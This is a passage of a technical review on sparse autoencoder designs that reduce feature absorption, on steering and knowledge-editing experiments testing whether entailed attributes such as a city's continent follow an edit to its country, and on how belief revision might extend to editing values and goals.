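Several groups have redesigned sparse autoencoders so that a latent for Europe keeps firing when a latent for France does. The best of these designs cut absorption in the first-letter test by a factor of five or more, usually with a small loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activation. These designs help anyone who needs a reliable detector for a broad concept, but they are weaker evidence about how the language model itself relates Europe to France, because some of them assign parents regardless of the data.

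In the previous section's example, France's activation was p + c, where p is the Europe direction and c is a perpendicular direction specific to France, each of length 1. To get a Europe latent along p and a France latent that adds only c, researchers have to change the loss or the rules about which latents can fire.

### Rebuilding the activation from part of the dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order. The first group of latents has to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

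Σ |x − x̂ₘ|²,

where the sum runs over the group sizes m, and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose the Europe latent is in the first group and the France latent appears only in the full dictionary. If both fire for France, the first group produces p but not c, for a squared error of 1, and the full dictionary makes no error. If the France latent has absorbed the Europe direction and the Europe latent stays off, the first group produces nothing, and its squared error is |p + c|² = 2. Keeping the Europe latent off used to add nothing to the loss, but now it adds 1.

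Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a first group of 2,048. With an average of 40 latents active, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka version explained 70% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Reducing absorption should lose some accuracy, because absorption lets a dictionary rebuild activations with fewer latents.

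A Matryoshka dictionary places the Europe latent, along with about 2,000 others, in an earlier group than the France latent, but it doesn't record that France belongs to Europe. To find a latent's parent, researchers have to look for latents that fire together.

### Tying each child to a parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the link into the dictionary, following the geometry of the layered view. Their hierarchical autoencoder has a top level where 32 latents fire for each input. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children. For France, it could work like this:

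1. The Europe latent fires and contributes p.
2. This opens Europe's dictionary, which reads a summary of the activation in only four or eight dimensions.
3. The France child fires, and no other child of Europe can. Its output, converted back to the full space, adds c.

Children don't count towards the limit of 32, so representing France as Europe plus a difference uses no more of that limit than a single France latent would. Absorption is still possible, because France could have its own top-level latent. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Muchane and colleagues found less absorption than in a standard autoencoder, and it rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. They also report much better reconstruction, but the comparison favours their design because each of its 32 top-level latents can have an active child, for a total of 64, while the standard autoencoder had 32.

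The design also follows the theory behind it only loosely. Under that theory, 16 children would need 15 dimensions, but the version with 16 children gives them four.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Each latent, except those at the root, has one assigned parent, and its strength becomes zero whenever that parent is off. A France latent assigned to the Europe latent could fire for Paris only if the Europe latent also fired, so it couldn't absorb Europe. Training also uses a loss for each level, much like the Matryoshka loss, and periodically moves children that never fire to parents whose inputs still have large errors.

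On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, the tree design had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka autoencoder and reconstructed the activations more accurately. Its main drawback is that more of its latents never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the tree's rigid structure.

The feature forest in *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) represents France differently. It consists of four autoencoders with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, each of which rebuilds the whole activation by itself. A latent has at most one parent, in the next smaller autoencoder, and the 20% with the weakest matches have none. Training uses a penalty to push each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's, and sometimes replaces a parent with its children when rebuilding an activation.

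The smallest autoencoder might therefore represent France with a Europe latent, and a larger one might use a France latent along p + c. The France latent replaces the Europe latent instead of adding to it. This design builds its tree from feature splitting, which other designs treat as a fault. The link between parent and child is also only a tendency, since a child can fire when its parent doesn't.

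At the largest size, on an absorption scale where higher is better, the forest scored 0.92 and separately trained autoencoders scored 0.84. Both explained 71% of the variation. At the smallest size, the forest's absorption score was slightly worse, at 0.983 compared with 0.988.

### Extracting one latent at a time

Most autoencoders calculate the strengths of all their latents at once. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) adapted matching pursuit, an older technique that selects latents one at a time. At each step, the encoder picks the latent that best matches what remains of the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution. Given France's activation, it could select the latent along p (Europe), subtract its contribution, and then select the latent along c (France's own part).

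This works only if the dictionary has no latent for France as a whole. Such a latent would have an inner product of 1.41 with the activation, while the latents along p and c would each have 1. The encoder would select the France latent first, leaving a residual of zero, so the Europe latent would stay off. Matching pursuit finds a parent and a difference if training has produced latents for them, but it doesn't by itself prevent absorption.

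That may explain what Cao and colleagues found when they compared the designs on GPT-2 small: matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstruction but had clearly more absorption than even a standard autoencoder. Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit mainly on image models and present it as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a better autoencoder in general.

### Penalties on a flat dictionary

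Penalising similarity between latents can also reduce absorption, and doesn't require specifying which latents are parents and which are children. An absorbed France latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the Europe latent, whereas latents along p and c have a cosine of 0. OrtSAE, a method from 2025, therefore penalises high cosines between latents. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty, the sum of the squared inner products between latents.

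Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also look at how strongly the latents fire across many inputs. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add the penalty

ρ² · (|Zᵢ| + |Zⱼ|).

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or 0 if the cosine is negative. |Zᵢ| is the length of the list of latent i's strengths over a batch of inputs. Take a batch of three German cities and one French city:

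| Code | Europe latent | France latent | Sum of strengths | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Absorbed | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 1.73 + 1.41 ≈ 3.15 |

The usual L1 penalty adds up the strengths, so it favours absorption. The sum of lengths favours the separate code. The factor ρ² reinforces this because it is 0 for the separate code and 0.5 for the absorbed one. It also does not affect unrelated latents.

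If most of the cities were French, the sum of lengths would favour absorption too. The theoretical guarantee therefore depends on the parent occurring often enough without the child. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs in their trained autoencoders.

They also made the most direct comparison between these approaches, shown in the next table. All the autoencoders had 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The figures are averages over five training runs. "Predictions preserved" measures how closely the model's next-word probabilities match the originals when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 for a perfect match. "Interpretability" measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict where it fires.

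| Design | Absorption | Predictions preserved | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |

Matryoshka has the least absorption but preserves the predictions least well, though by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The consistency penalty removes about two-thirds of the absorption with no measurable drawback. The penalty's advantage over OrtSAE on absorption is within the uncertainty of the two averages. The four designs show no clear difference in interpretability.

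The trade-off also varies by layer. At layer 20 of the same model, Matryoshka again had the least absorption and tied with the consistency penalty for the best score on predictions. A small loss of accuracy seems worth accepting to monitor a broad concept with a latent that has far fewer gaps, but a penalty might be better for replacing activations without disturbing the model.

Less absorption did not make city attributes easier to separate. On the test based on *RAVEL*, the consistency penalty did about as well as BatchTopK, and the largest autoencoder in the forest scored 0.654, compared with 0.661 for its separately trained counterpart. But the test penalises entailed changes, so it can't measure how well a dictionary handles entailment.

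### Recovering a tree that researchers planted

Bussmann and colleagues compared standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial activations built from 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could be active only if its parent was. Each autoencoder had exactly 20 latents. The standard one showed absorption, while the Matryoshka one recovered the features almost perfectly.

Costa and colleagues used a similar tree with 11 parents, three of which had three children each, and varied how similar siblings were. The standard designs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka kept parents and children apart but made siblings point partly away from each other, unlike in the data. Matching pursuit recovered both relations as long as siblings weren't too similar.

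The Matryoshka loss can produce this distortion by itself. Suppose France, Germany and Italy are equally common and every European city is in one of them. If the first group has a single latent for all three, error is lowest when that latent points at their average, which is p plus a third of each country's own direction. The France latent then has to add the other two-thirds of France's direction and subtract the German and Italian thirds. Any two of these country latents have a cosine of −0.5, although the countries' own directions are perpendicular.

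It isn't obvious that this is a mistake. Writing a for the average of the three countries' own directions,

p + c = (p + a) + (c − a).

Both decompositions reconstruct France, Germany and Italy exactly, each from a parent and a child. If the parent never occurs without one of its children, we cannot tell from the activations alone which direction represents Europe. Under the Matryoshka loss, the parent is the average of the country vectors, and Park and colleagues' parent vectors are also roughly the average of their children's vectors. Text that mentions Europe without naming a country could help identify the direction, but only if the model represents Europe the same way there.

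Tests on data with a planted tree show whether a method can recover a real hierarchy. To check whether it also produces false ones, researchers would need to test it on data with correlated features but no nesting. If the method arranged those features into a convincing tree too, the trees it produces for language models would be much weaker evidence that the models' features are nested.

### Does the tree belong to the model?

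The usual way to identify parents is to look at which latents fire together. If the Europe latent is active nearly every time the France latent is, Europe counts as the parent. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage:

coverage = (inputs where both fire) / (inputs where the child fires).

They found that unrelated latents can pass this test. In one of their autoencoders, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" had three apparent children. Two of them covered special cases of time, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those words. Another latent fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as a parent of most of the interpretable latents.

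Requiring a child to fire only with its parent doesn't solve this, and might make it worse. If training has made a political latent the child of the time latent, the political latent can contribute only when the time latent fires at least weakly, so the architecture would guarantee perfect coverage even though the pair is meaningless.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires both latents to point towards the child's concept. They train a probe to detect where the child fires, take its direction d*, and calculate

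score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent).

If d* is the direction of France's activation, latents along p and c each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. The parent's cosine was much lower for the political and time latents than for the two genuine children.

Neither condition is enough alone. An absorbed France latent would also score 0.71 with Europe, and only coverage would show that the Europe latent does not activate. In a real case, a latent for word beginnings such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, but coverage rules out the word-beginning latent as the parent.

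The tree design produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did. But its training encourages such pairs, and some of its assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition. The forest's parents and children fire together more consistently than latents that Luo and colleagues matched after training separate autoencoders. But like the tree's training, the forest's loss encourages this agreement. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches are a fault of the method or a sign that some activations aren't hierarchical.

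A child latent can be meaningfully related to its parent without entailing it. In the hierarchical autoencoder, a "Bay Area" latent has a child for "Stanford", and being at Stanford does entail being in the Bay Area. But a "marriage" latent has children for "engagement" and "divorce", which are subtopics of marriage, not kinds of marriage. Treating every link as an entailment would therefore lead to false conclusions, such as that divorced people are married.

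If a tree of latents reflects structure in the model, different training runs of the autoencoder should find much the same tree. It is uncertain whether even individual latents recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between pairs of autoencoders and found two distinct groups: those with a close counterpart in the other autoencoder and those with none, many of which were still interpretable. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels either. A link between two latents can recur only if both latents do, so researchers would need to check which links recur before attributing them to the model.

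Concepts with several parents are the hardest case for these designs. The tree and the forest allow each concept only one parent, so they can't place Turkey under both Europe and Asia. If the tree design assigned Turkey to Europe, the Turkey latent would be off whenever the Europe latent was off, even in a passage about Asia. The hierarchical autoencoder would need one Turkey child under Europe and another under Asia. Matryoshka, matching pursuit and the flat penalties let the Europe, Asia and Turkey latents all fire together, but they don't record which of them are the parents.

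An autoencoder that allows only one parent per latent will arrange concepts in a tree even if some of them have several parents in the model. The tree shape then comes from the autoencoder's rule rather than from the model. A better test would let each latent have any number of parents. If most latents still had only one, and separately trained dictionaries contained the same links, the tree would be more likely to come from the model.

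## When one attribute is edited, do the attributes it entails follow?

An autoencoder's rules can produce a tree by themselves, so editing a language model is a better way to learn how it links country and continent. Researchers can change a city's country partway through the network and check whether the model's answer about its continent also changes. They judge the result by two standards. *RAVEL*, by Huang and colleagues, uses the isolation standard, which requires the answers about all other attributes, including the one about continent, to stay the same. The consistency standard requires the answers to fit together, so the continent should be the one that contains the new country.

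| Edit to Paris's country | Continent under isolation | Continent under consistency |
|---|---|---|
| France to Germany | Europe | Europe |
| France to Japan | Europe | Asia |

The standards agree on the sibling edit and disagree on the cross-branch edit.

### Steering an item towards a new parent

Sakata and colleagues made both kinds of edit in four open models, two Llama and two Qwen3, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, keeping only items whose parents the model could already name. Their method, described earlier, estimates a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's and inverts it to get a direction for each parent. For locations, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

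They measured two things. Decoding accuracy is how often the right parent's direction has the largest inner product with the child's activation. Steering success is how often an edit makes the new parent more probable than the old one. To change Paris's country from France to Germany, they altered the activation h at the end of the city's name, at every layer:

h_new = h + β · |h| · (v_Germany − v_France),

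where v is a country's direction and β is about 0.1. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five hierarchies, with two simpler ways of finding directions.

| Source of the directions | Decoding accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Child-to-parent map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

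Random steps of the same length almost never worked (0.001), so the direction matters. But the steering test is lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. When Sakata and colleagues compared all the answer options, the intended parent ranked first in 31% of the edits that left the higher levels unchanged. Adding the same step to items with a third parent, such as Spanish cities, also turned 21% of correct answers into wrong ones.

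The directions that steer the model are largely specific to each hierarchy. A single map for all five hierarchies still gave a decoding accuracy of 0.66, but steering success fell to 0.36. A map estimated on one hierarchy often still worked for decoding another, but steering success dropped sharply, and for some pairs steering almost never succeeded. The model therefore has no general "parent" direction that works for both cities and animals.

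Sakata and colleagues also report that the five sets of parent directions have similar shapes. On a measure of how points cluster and form loops, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a control, such as nouns from film reviews. This is weaker evidence than the steering results because the points for the hierarchies had passed through the inverted maps, which could have made them more alike, while the points for the nouns were unprocessed activations.

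In Qwen3 14B, the gap already noted for organisms held on average across the five hierarchies, with parents easy to decode (0.74) but hard to steer (0.35). These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and that wording accounts for some of the difficulty in steering. When the model instead completed a sentence such as "Dolphin is a", even the directions from simple averages steered it 54% of the time on organisms, compared with 15% on multiple-choice questions.

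The success of an edit also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded 40% of the time when applied only to layers 1 to 10, but 4% of the time when applied only to layers 12 to 21. By the later layers, the model has probably moved most of the information it needs from the city's name to the position where it will answer. An edit there could leave the continent unchanged because it came too late, so this wouldn't show that the two attributes are separate.

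### Editing the country and asking about the continent

The location hierarchy has three levels above a city: country, region and continent. For Tokyo, these are Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the country, then asked about each level in a separate run. Changing Japan to China should leave the region and continent the same, while changing it to France should change all three levels. For a level that should change, the edit succeeded if the new label became more probable than the old one. For a level that should stay the same, it succeeded if the original label remained the most probable option. The table gives the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B.

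| New country | Country changes | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 | 0.85 stay | 0.85 stay |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 | 0.55 change | 0.85 stay |
| On another continent | 0.30 | 0.56 change | 0.63 change |

In one case where all the attributes changed, the edit replaced Israel with Morocco as the country of the town of Tiberias. "Northern Africa" then became more probable than "Western Asia", and "Africa" more probable than "Asia", although the edit used only the directions for the two countries.

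The directions from simple averages changed the three levels in 12%, 28% and 35% of edits to another continent, and those from the linear classifier changed them in 14%, 33% and 37%. Both preserved the levels that should not change about as often as the child-to-parent map did. An edit that does nothing also leaves the continent unchanged, so the 0.85 scores are little evidence of consistency by themselves. The evidence for consistency is that the child-to-parent map changed the continent in 63% of the edits that should change it and usually left it unchanged in the others.

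Sakata and colleagues warn that these are averages for separate questions, and don't show that the model rewrote the whole chain for any one city or updated the levels in order from the city upward. In fact, it often didn't rewrite the whole chain. When the edit crossed continents, the continent changed for 63% of places and the country for only 30%. For at least 33% of places, then, the model favoured the new continent over the old one but still favoured the old country over the new one. For example, after an edit meant to move a French city to Japan, the model would often have placed the city in Asia but still in France.

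### Why the continent changes more easily than the country

The same pattern appeared in the other three models. In Qwen3 14B, edits to another continent changed the country 2% of the time and the continent 51% of the time. The pattern also appeared for people, whose occupations fall into broader groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to change both levels changed the occupation 4% of the time and the broader group 71% of the time.

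The simplest form of the rule view doesn't fit this result, because if the model worked out the continent only from the country it was about to name, the continent would change no more often than the country. The layered view fits better, because the step from France to Japan contains a step from Europe to Asia. But if the edit carried the continent and country parts equally well, both answers should change together.

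One possibility is that the edit carries the continent part better. In the earlier four-dimensional example, France was (2, 0, 1, 0) and Japan was (0, 2, 0, 1). Suppose an edit moves the continent part 60% of the way to Japan's but leaves the country part alone. The result is (0.8, 1.2, 1, 0), which has these readings:

- Europe 1.6 and Asia 2.4, so the model would answer "Asia";
- France 2.6 and Japan 2.4, so it would still answer "France".

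This could easily happen with directions from an inverted map. Sakata and colleagues kept only the map's 160 strongest dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, which probably preserves broad distinctions, such as Europe against Asia, better than the details that separate a country from its neighbours.

Differences in the questions may also contribute. The researchers had checked that the model knew each single link, such as Tokyo to Japan and Japan to Eastern Asia, but not that it could go straight from Tokyo to Asia. Without any edit, the models' accuracy at the levels that should stay the same ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the model and hierarchy. If the model is less sure of the continent, a weaker edit will change its answer. The failures fit both this explanation and the geometric one. In Llama 3.1 8B, across all five hierarchies, the top answer was the same before and after the edit in 86%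 of failed changes, so most of the failed edits were too weak rather than misdirected.

To tell the two explanations apart, one could compare only places where the country and continent answers had equal leads before the edit. If the continent still changed more often, the directions would be the more likely cause.

### Changing the weights

Edits to activations last only while the model processes one text. To correct or update a fact permanently, researchers change the model's weights, which is called knowledge editing. Early work mostly checked whether the model could repeat the new fact and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that changing Rome's country from Italy to France in the model should also change the Colosseum's country. Their benchmark, *RippleEdits*,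 includes the rule that a place is on the same continent as its country.

The editing methods of the time averaged between 38 and 66% across the benchmark's six tests, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and facts that the model had known beforehand. They also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and well-known subjects, this scored 57% on logical consequences, compared with 22% for ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer. It also kept 78% of the facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 21% for ROME. The model could evidently draw many of the consequences once the new fact was in the prompt.

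Two other early benchmarks show the same gap between a fact and its consequences. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) edits a fact, such as who the British prime minister is, and then asks questions that depend on it, such as who the prime minister is married to. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of these questions correctly, although it had answered 40.5% of the original versions. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) edits categories, for example turning a cobra into a dog. The cobra should then bark, but it should keep any properties that snakes and dogs share. Llama-2 7B gave the right new properties 43% of the time after ROME edits and 47% with an "Imagine" prompt, while people scored 86%. It gave the right shared properties 76% of the time after ROME edits and 91% with the prompt, compared with 78% for the unedited model.

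Newer methods for editing weights directly still miss most of an edit's logical consequences. In the tests reported in *SUIT* (2025), which used 100 *RippleEdits* edits, AlphaEdit and SUIT itself got 21% and 26% of these consequences right, compared with 19% for MEMIT, an older method that Cohen and colleagues had also tested.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for why entailed attributes can fail to follow an edit. Suppose a model learns in training that a person is now a citizen of Japan. When asked for her country, it answers "Japan" almost every time. But when asked for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of, and answering without step-by-step reasoning, it often names her old country's head of state or just answers "Japan". To answer correctly, the model has to turn the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" into a representation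 that later layers can treat as Japan.

Shi examined the activation at the end of that phrase in Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 24 of 28, where the model finishes using it, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and 38% afterwards. Training had taught the model to produce the word "Japan" near the output, but in most questions the phrase's activation still represented the old country. When Shi replaced it with the model's activation for the new country's name in a neutral sentence, accuracy rose from at most 28% to about 55%, so the second step worked more often when it had the right input.

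Shi therefore added a term to the training loss,

|h − e|² / |e|²,

where h is the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's activation for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the same phrase unchanged for other people. The table shows accuracy on 213 *MQuAKE* questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step.

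| Model | Original facts, before editing | Ordinary training | Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The model used the new facts in this way more often than it had used its original ones. But the edits also corrupted between 34 and 54% of the facts it had previously gotten right about other subjects of the same relation, though ordinary training corrupted even more.

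These results support the rule view for links such as a country and its head of state. They are weaker evidence about country and continent, because Shi's questions mention the intermediate step. The question "What continent is Paris in?" doesn't mention a country, so a model could answer it from a continent stored with Paris, and correcting how it represents "the country Paris is in" wouldn't necessarily change that answer. The *SUIT* tests give mixed evidence on whether mentioning the intermediate step helps. All three methods did better on questions that go from the new fact to a further fact, as Shi's do, than on questions about logical consequences, which don't mention an intermediate step. But all three methods failed every question that reached the edited fact through another subject, even though those questions also mention an intermediate step.

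### Other ways to make the consequences follow

The new fact must also be available early enough for the next step to use it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore inserts copies of a fact at layers 5 to 20, so that at least one comes before the layer that uses it.

Step-by-step reasoning avoids the timing problem because the model writes out the intermediate answer and reads it back. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of ROME-edited GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9%. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores new facts in memory entries that particular sequences of words activate, reports nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method when the model reasons step by step. A model that reasons before it answers may therefore seem consistent even if its direct answers aren't.

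Another approach is to train the model on a new fact's consequences. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) places each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that combine it with older facts. Shi tested a version of this training, and it raised accuracy on the *MQuAKE* questions to only 34–38%.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most in this field, on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false facts. One set of documents described a world where people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the fact only indirectly, such as an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. After this training, the model's answers were usually consistent with the false fact, while after editing with AlphaEdit they mostly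 were not.

The results were weaker for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model had evidently kept the old knowledge alongside the new. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found something similar when it trained models on one set of categories and then regrouped the same items into new ones. These models learned the new categories less well than models that had never seen the old ones.

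### Which beliefs should change?

All these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from an edit. Philosophers and logicians have long studied that question as belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the best-known theory, AGM, in the 1980s. AGM represents beliefs as a set that contains everything that logically follows from it (*From Doyle to AGM*, 2026). A revision adds a new belief and removes others where necessary to keep the set consistent. The guiding idea is to change as little as possible (*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl*, 2025).

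Suppose someone holds these beliefs and then learns that Paris is in Japan:

- Paris is in France, and no city is in two countries.
- Every city in France is in Europe.
- Every city in Japan is in Asia.
- No city is on two continents.

Adding the belief that Paris is in Japan means giving up the belief that Paris is in France. But the old beliefs also implied that Paris is in Europe, which conflicts with the new belief and the rule that every city in Japan is in Asia. One can restore consistency by giving up "Paris is in Europe", as the consistency standard requires, or by keeping it and giving up the rule.

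So logic alone doesn't rule out the answer that isolation requires, which is that Paris is in Japan but still in Europe. But a model that gives this answer should also stop accepting the rule that Japanese cities are in Asia, and *RAVEL* doesn't check whether it does. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites the usual advice to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power. A rule about every Japanese city explains more than a single fact about Paris, so this advice favours keeping the rule and changing Paris's continent to Asia. The rule that every dog is an animal can't be given up at all, because it is part of what "dog" means.

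Deciding what should follow is harder when the edit changes the continent instead of the country, because a continent contains many countries. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Moving Paris to Asia likewise rules out France without selecting a replacement, so the edit is ambiguous under the constraint models described earlier, and someone has to choose a policy for resolving it.

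One policy is to rescale the model's existing probabilities. Suppose a model gives an invented town a 20% chance of being in China, a 10% chance of being in Japan and a 70% chance of being outside Asia. Given that the town is in Asia, the chances become 67% for China and 33% for Japan. This works for an unfamiliar town, but for Paris the model's probabilities for both countries are close to zero, and the ratio between them may be little more than noise.

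Another policy, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is to choose the possible world most similar to ours, but the answer then depends on which kind of similarity matters most. The model should place Paris in a country in western Asia if distance matters most, or in one where many people speak French if language does. The model could also answer that the country is unknown, which is arguably the best reply when nothing else is available, but would count as a failure in *RippleEdits*.

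Current editing methods don't reliably follow even a clearly specified policy. Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others likely. A person's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. The researchers could therefore calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit:

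P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school),

where the sum runs over all schools. After the edits, the model gave the new fact every time. When that fact should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model was right 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. These consequences were only probable, so this is also a harder test than country and continent.

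### The case for leaving entailed facts alone

Fiction is the clearest reason to allow impossible combinations of attributes, but a story also supplies other facts, such as Japan having annexed Paris, and an edit can include them. Slocum and colleagues do this by describing the whole imagined world, which determines, for example, whether a new law of gravity changes the length of the year. An edit that only changes France to Japan has no such description, so it needs a default for what else changes.

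The consistency standard needs this context too, because Paris would still be in Europe if Japan had annexed it, but in Asia if the city had moved to Japan. A move would also change its longitude, and the new country doesn't determine the exact value. An edit that changes the continent to Asia but leaves the longitude at about 2 degrees east fits neither case. A version of *RAVEL* that scored consistency would therefore have to specify which case applies, and couldn't just change the expected continent.

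Diagnosis is a better reason for isolation. A researcher who wants to know where a model represents a city's country needs to distinguish an edit to the country from one that replaces everything about the city. If the continent, language and coordinates all change, the edit may have swapped one city for another. But sibling edits and attributes that the country doesn't determine can show whether an edit is too broad, without isolating the country from the continent. Training the edit to hold the continent fixed would also hide whether the model derives the continent from the country. To find that out, it would be better to leave the continent out of the training and record whether it changes.

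Some people want a model to work like a database, where changing one entry changes nothing else. A mistaken edit then does less damage. Hase and colleagues note that on this view, the people who maintain the model are responsible for any contradictions. But users can't see the entries. If a person's country has been edited, users may get the new country when they ask for it and the old country's head of state when they ask for that, with no warning that the two don't match.

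Working out the consequences of an edit also takes effort. Hase and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't spend all its effort on keeping its beliefs coherent, and nobody could list everything that would follow if the moon turned out to be made of cheese. It is therefore reasonable not to demand every consequence of an edit, but the continent should still be included, because anyone can look it up once they know the country.

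## Editing values and goals that entail one another

Values can entail one another as facts do. Cruelty is a kind of unkindness, so a model can't be cruel without being unkind. If editing a fact should also change the facts it entails, then editing a value should presumably change the values it entails. This inference from countries to values is untested. The studies described below measure how changing one trait affects others, but the traits they compare are only associated or compatible.

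### Three kinds of entailment between values

A specific trait entails a more general one, as a country entails its continent. Anyone who is cruel is unkind, but an unkind person may just be cold or rude. An edit that makes a model cruel should therefore also make it unkind, and an edit that removes all unkindness must also remove cruelty. Changing cruelty to rudeness is a sibling edit, which replaces one kind of unkindness with another and so leaves the model unkind.

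A general rule entails more specific ones. "Never deceive anyone" entails "Don't deceive this buyer" and the same instruction for every other person, so adding the rule to a model should change what it does in all these cases. An edit that adds only the instruction about the buyer shouldn't add the rule, because the reason for that instruction might apply only to this buyer. But if an edit permits the model to deceive this buyer, the model can't keep the rule without an exception.

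A goal entails a subgoal only together with a belief about means. Suppose an assistant has the goal of getting a parcel to Tokyo by Friday and believes that only air freight will arrive in time. It should then adopt the subgoal of booking air freight. With G for the goal, B for the belief and S for the subgoal,

G and B ⇒ S, and therefore not S ⇒ not G or not B.

Removing the subgoal is ambiguous, like moving Paris to Asia, because the assistant could either give up the Friday deadline or come to believe that a ship is fast enough. Changing the belief should remove the subgoal and leave the goal unchanged. There is no equivalent edit for country and continent, because the country alone determines the continent.

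| Link | Adding the first | Removing the first | Removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty entails unkindness | Adds unkindness | Leaves unkindness open | Removes cruelty |
| "Never deceive anyone" entails "Don't deceive this buyer" | Adds the instruction about the buyer | Leaves that instruction open | Removes the rule or adds an exception |
| A goal, given a belief, entails a subgoal | Adds the subgoal | Leaves the subgoal open | Removes the goal or changes the belief |

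Where the table doesn't settle whether a value or goal should remain after an edit, the answer depends on why the model had it. If the assistant chose air freight only to meet the deadline, removing the deadline should also remove the booking. If the customer also asked for air freight, the booking should stay. An edit is faulty if it leaves behind a subgoal that the model no longer has any reason to pursue, even if that subgoal contradicts nothing.

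Some links are also stricter than others. Nobody can be cruel without being unkind, but a person can accept a rule against deception and still deceive a buyer, or want an end and neglect the means. Accepting a rule or goal commits someone to acting on it, but they may not do so. Researchers therefore have to specify whether an edit should change what a model endorses, how it acts, or both.

### What the three views predict for values

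On the independence view, each value can change alone. An edit could remove unkindness and leave cruelty in place, or add a rule against deception without changing how the model treats any particular buyer. This is more plausible for goals, since a subgoal can exist without the goal that usually explains it.

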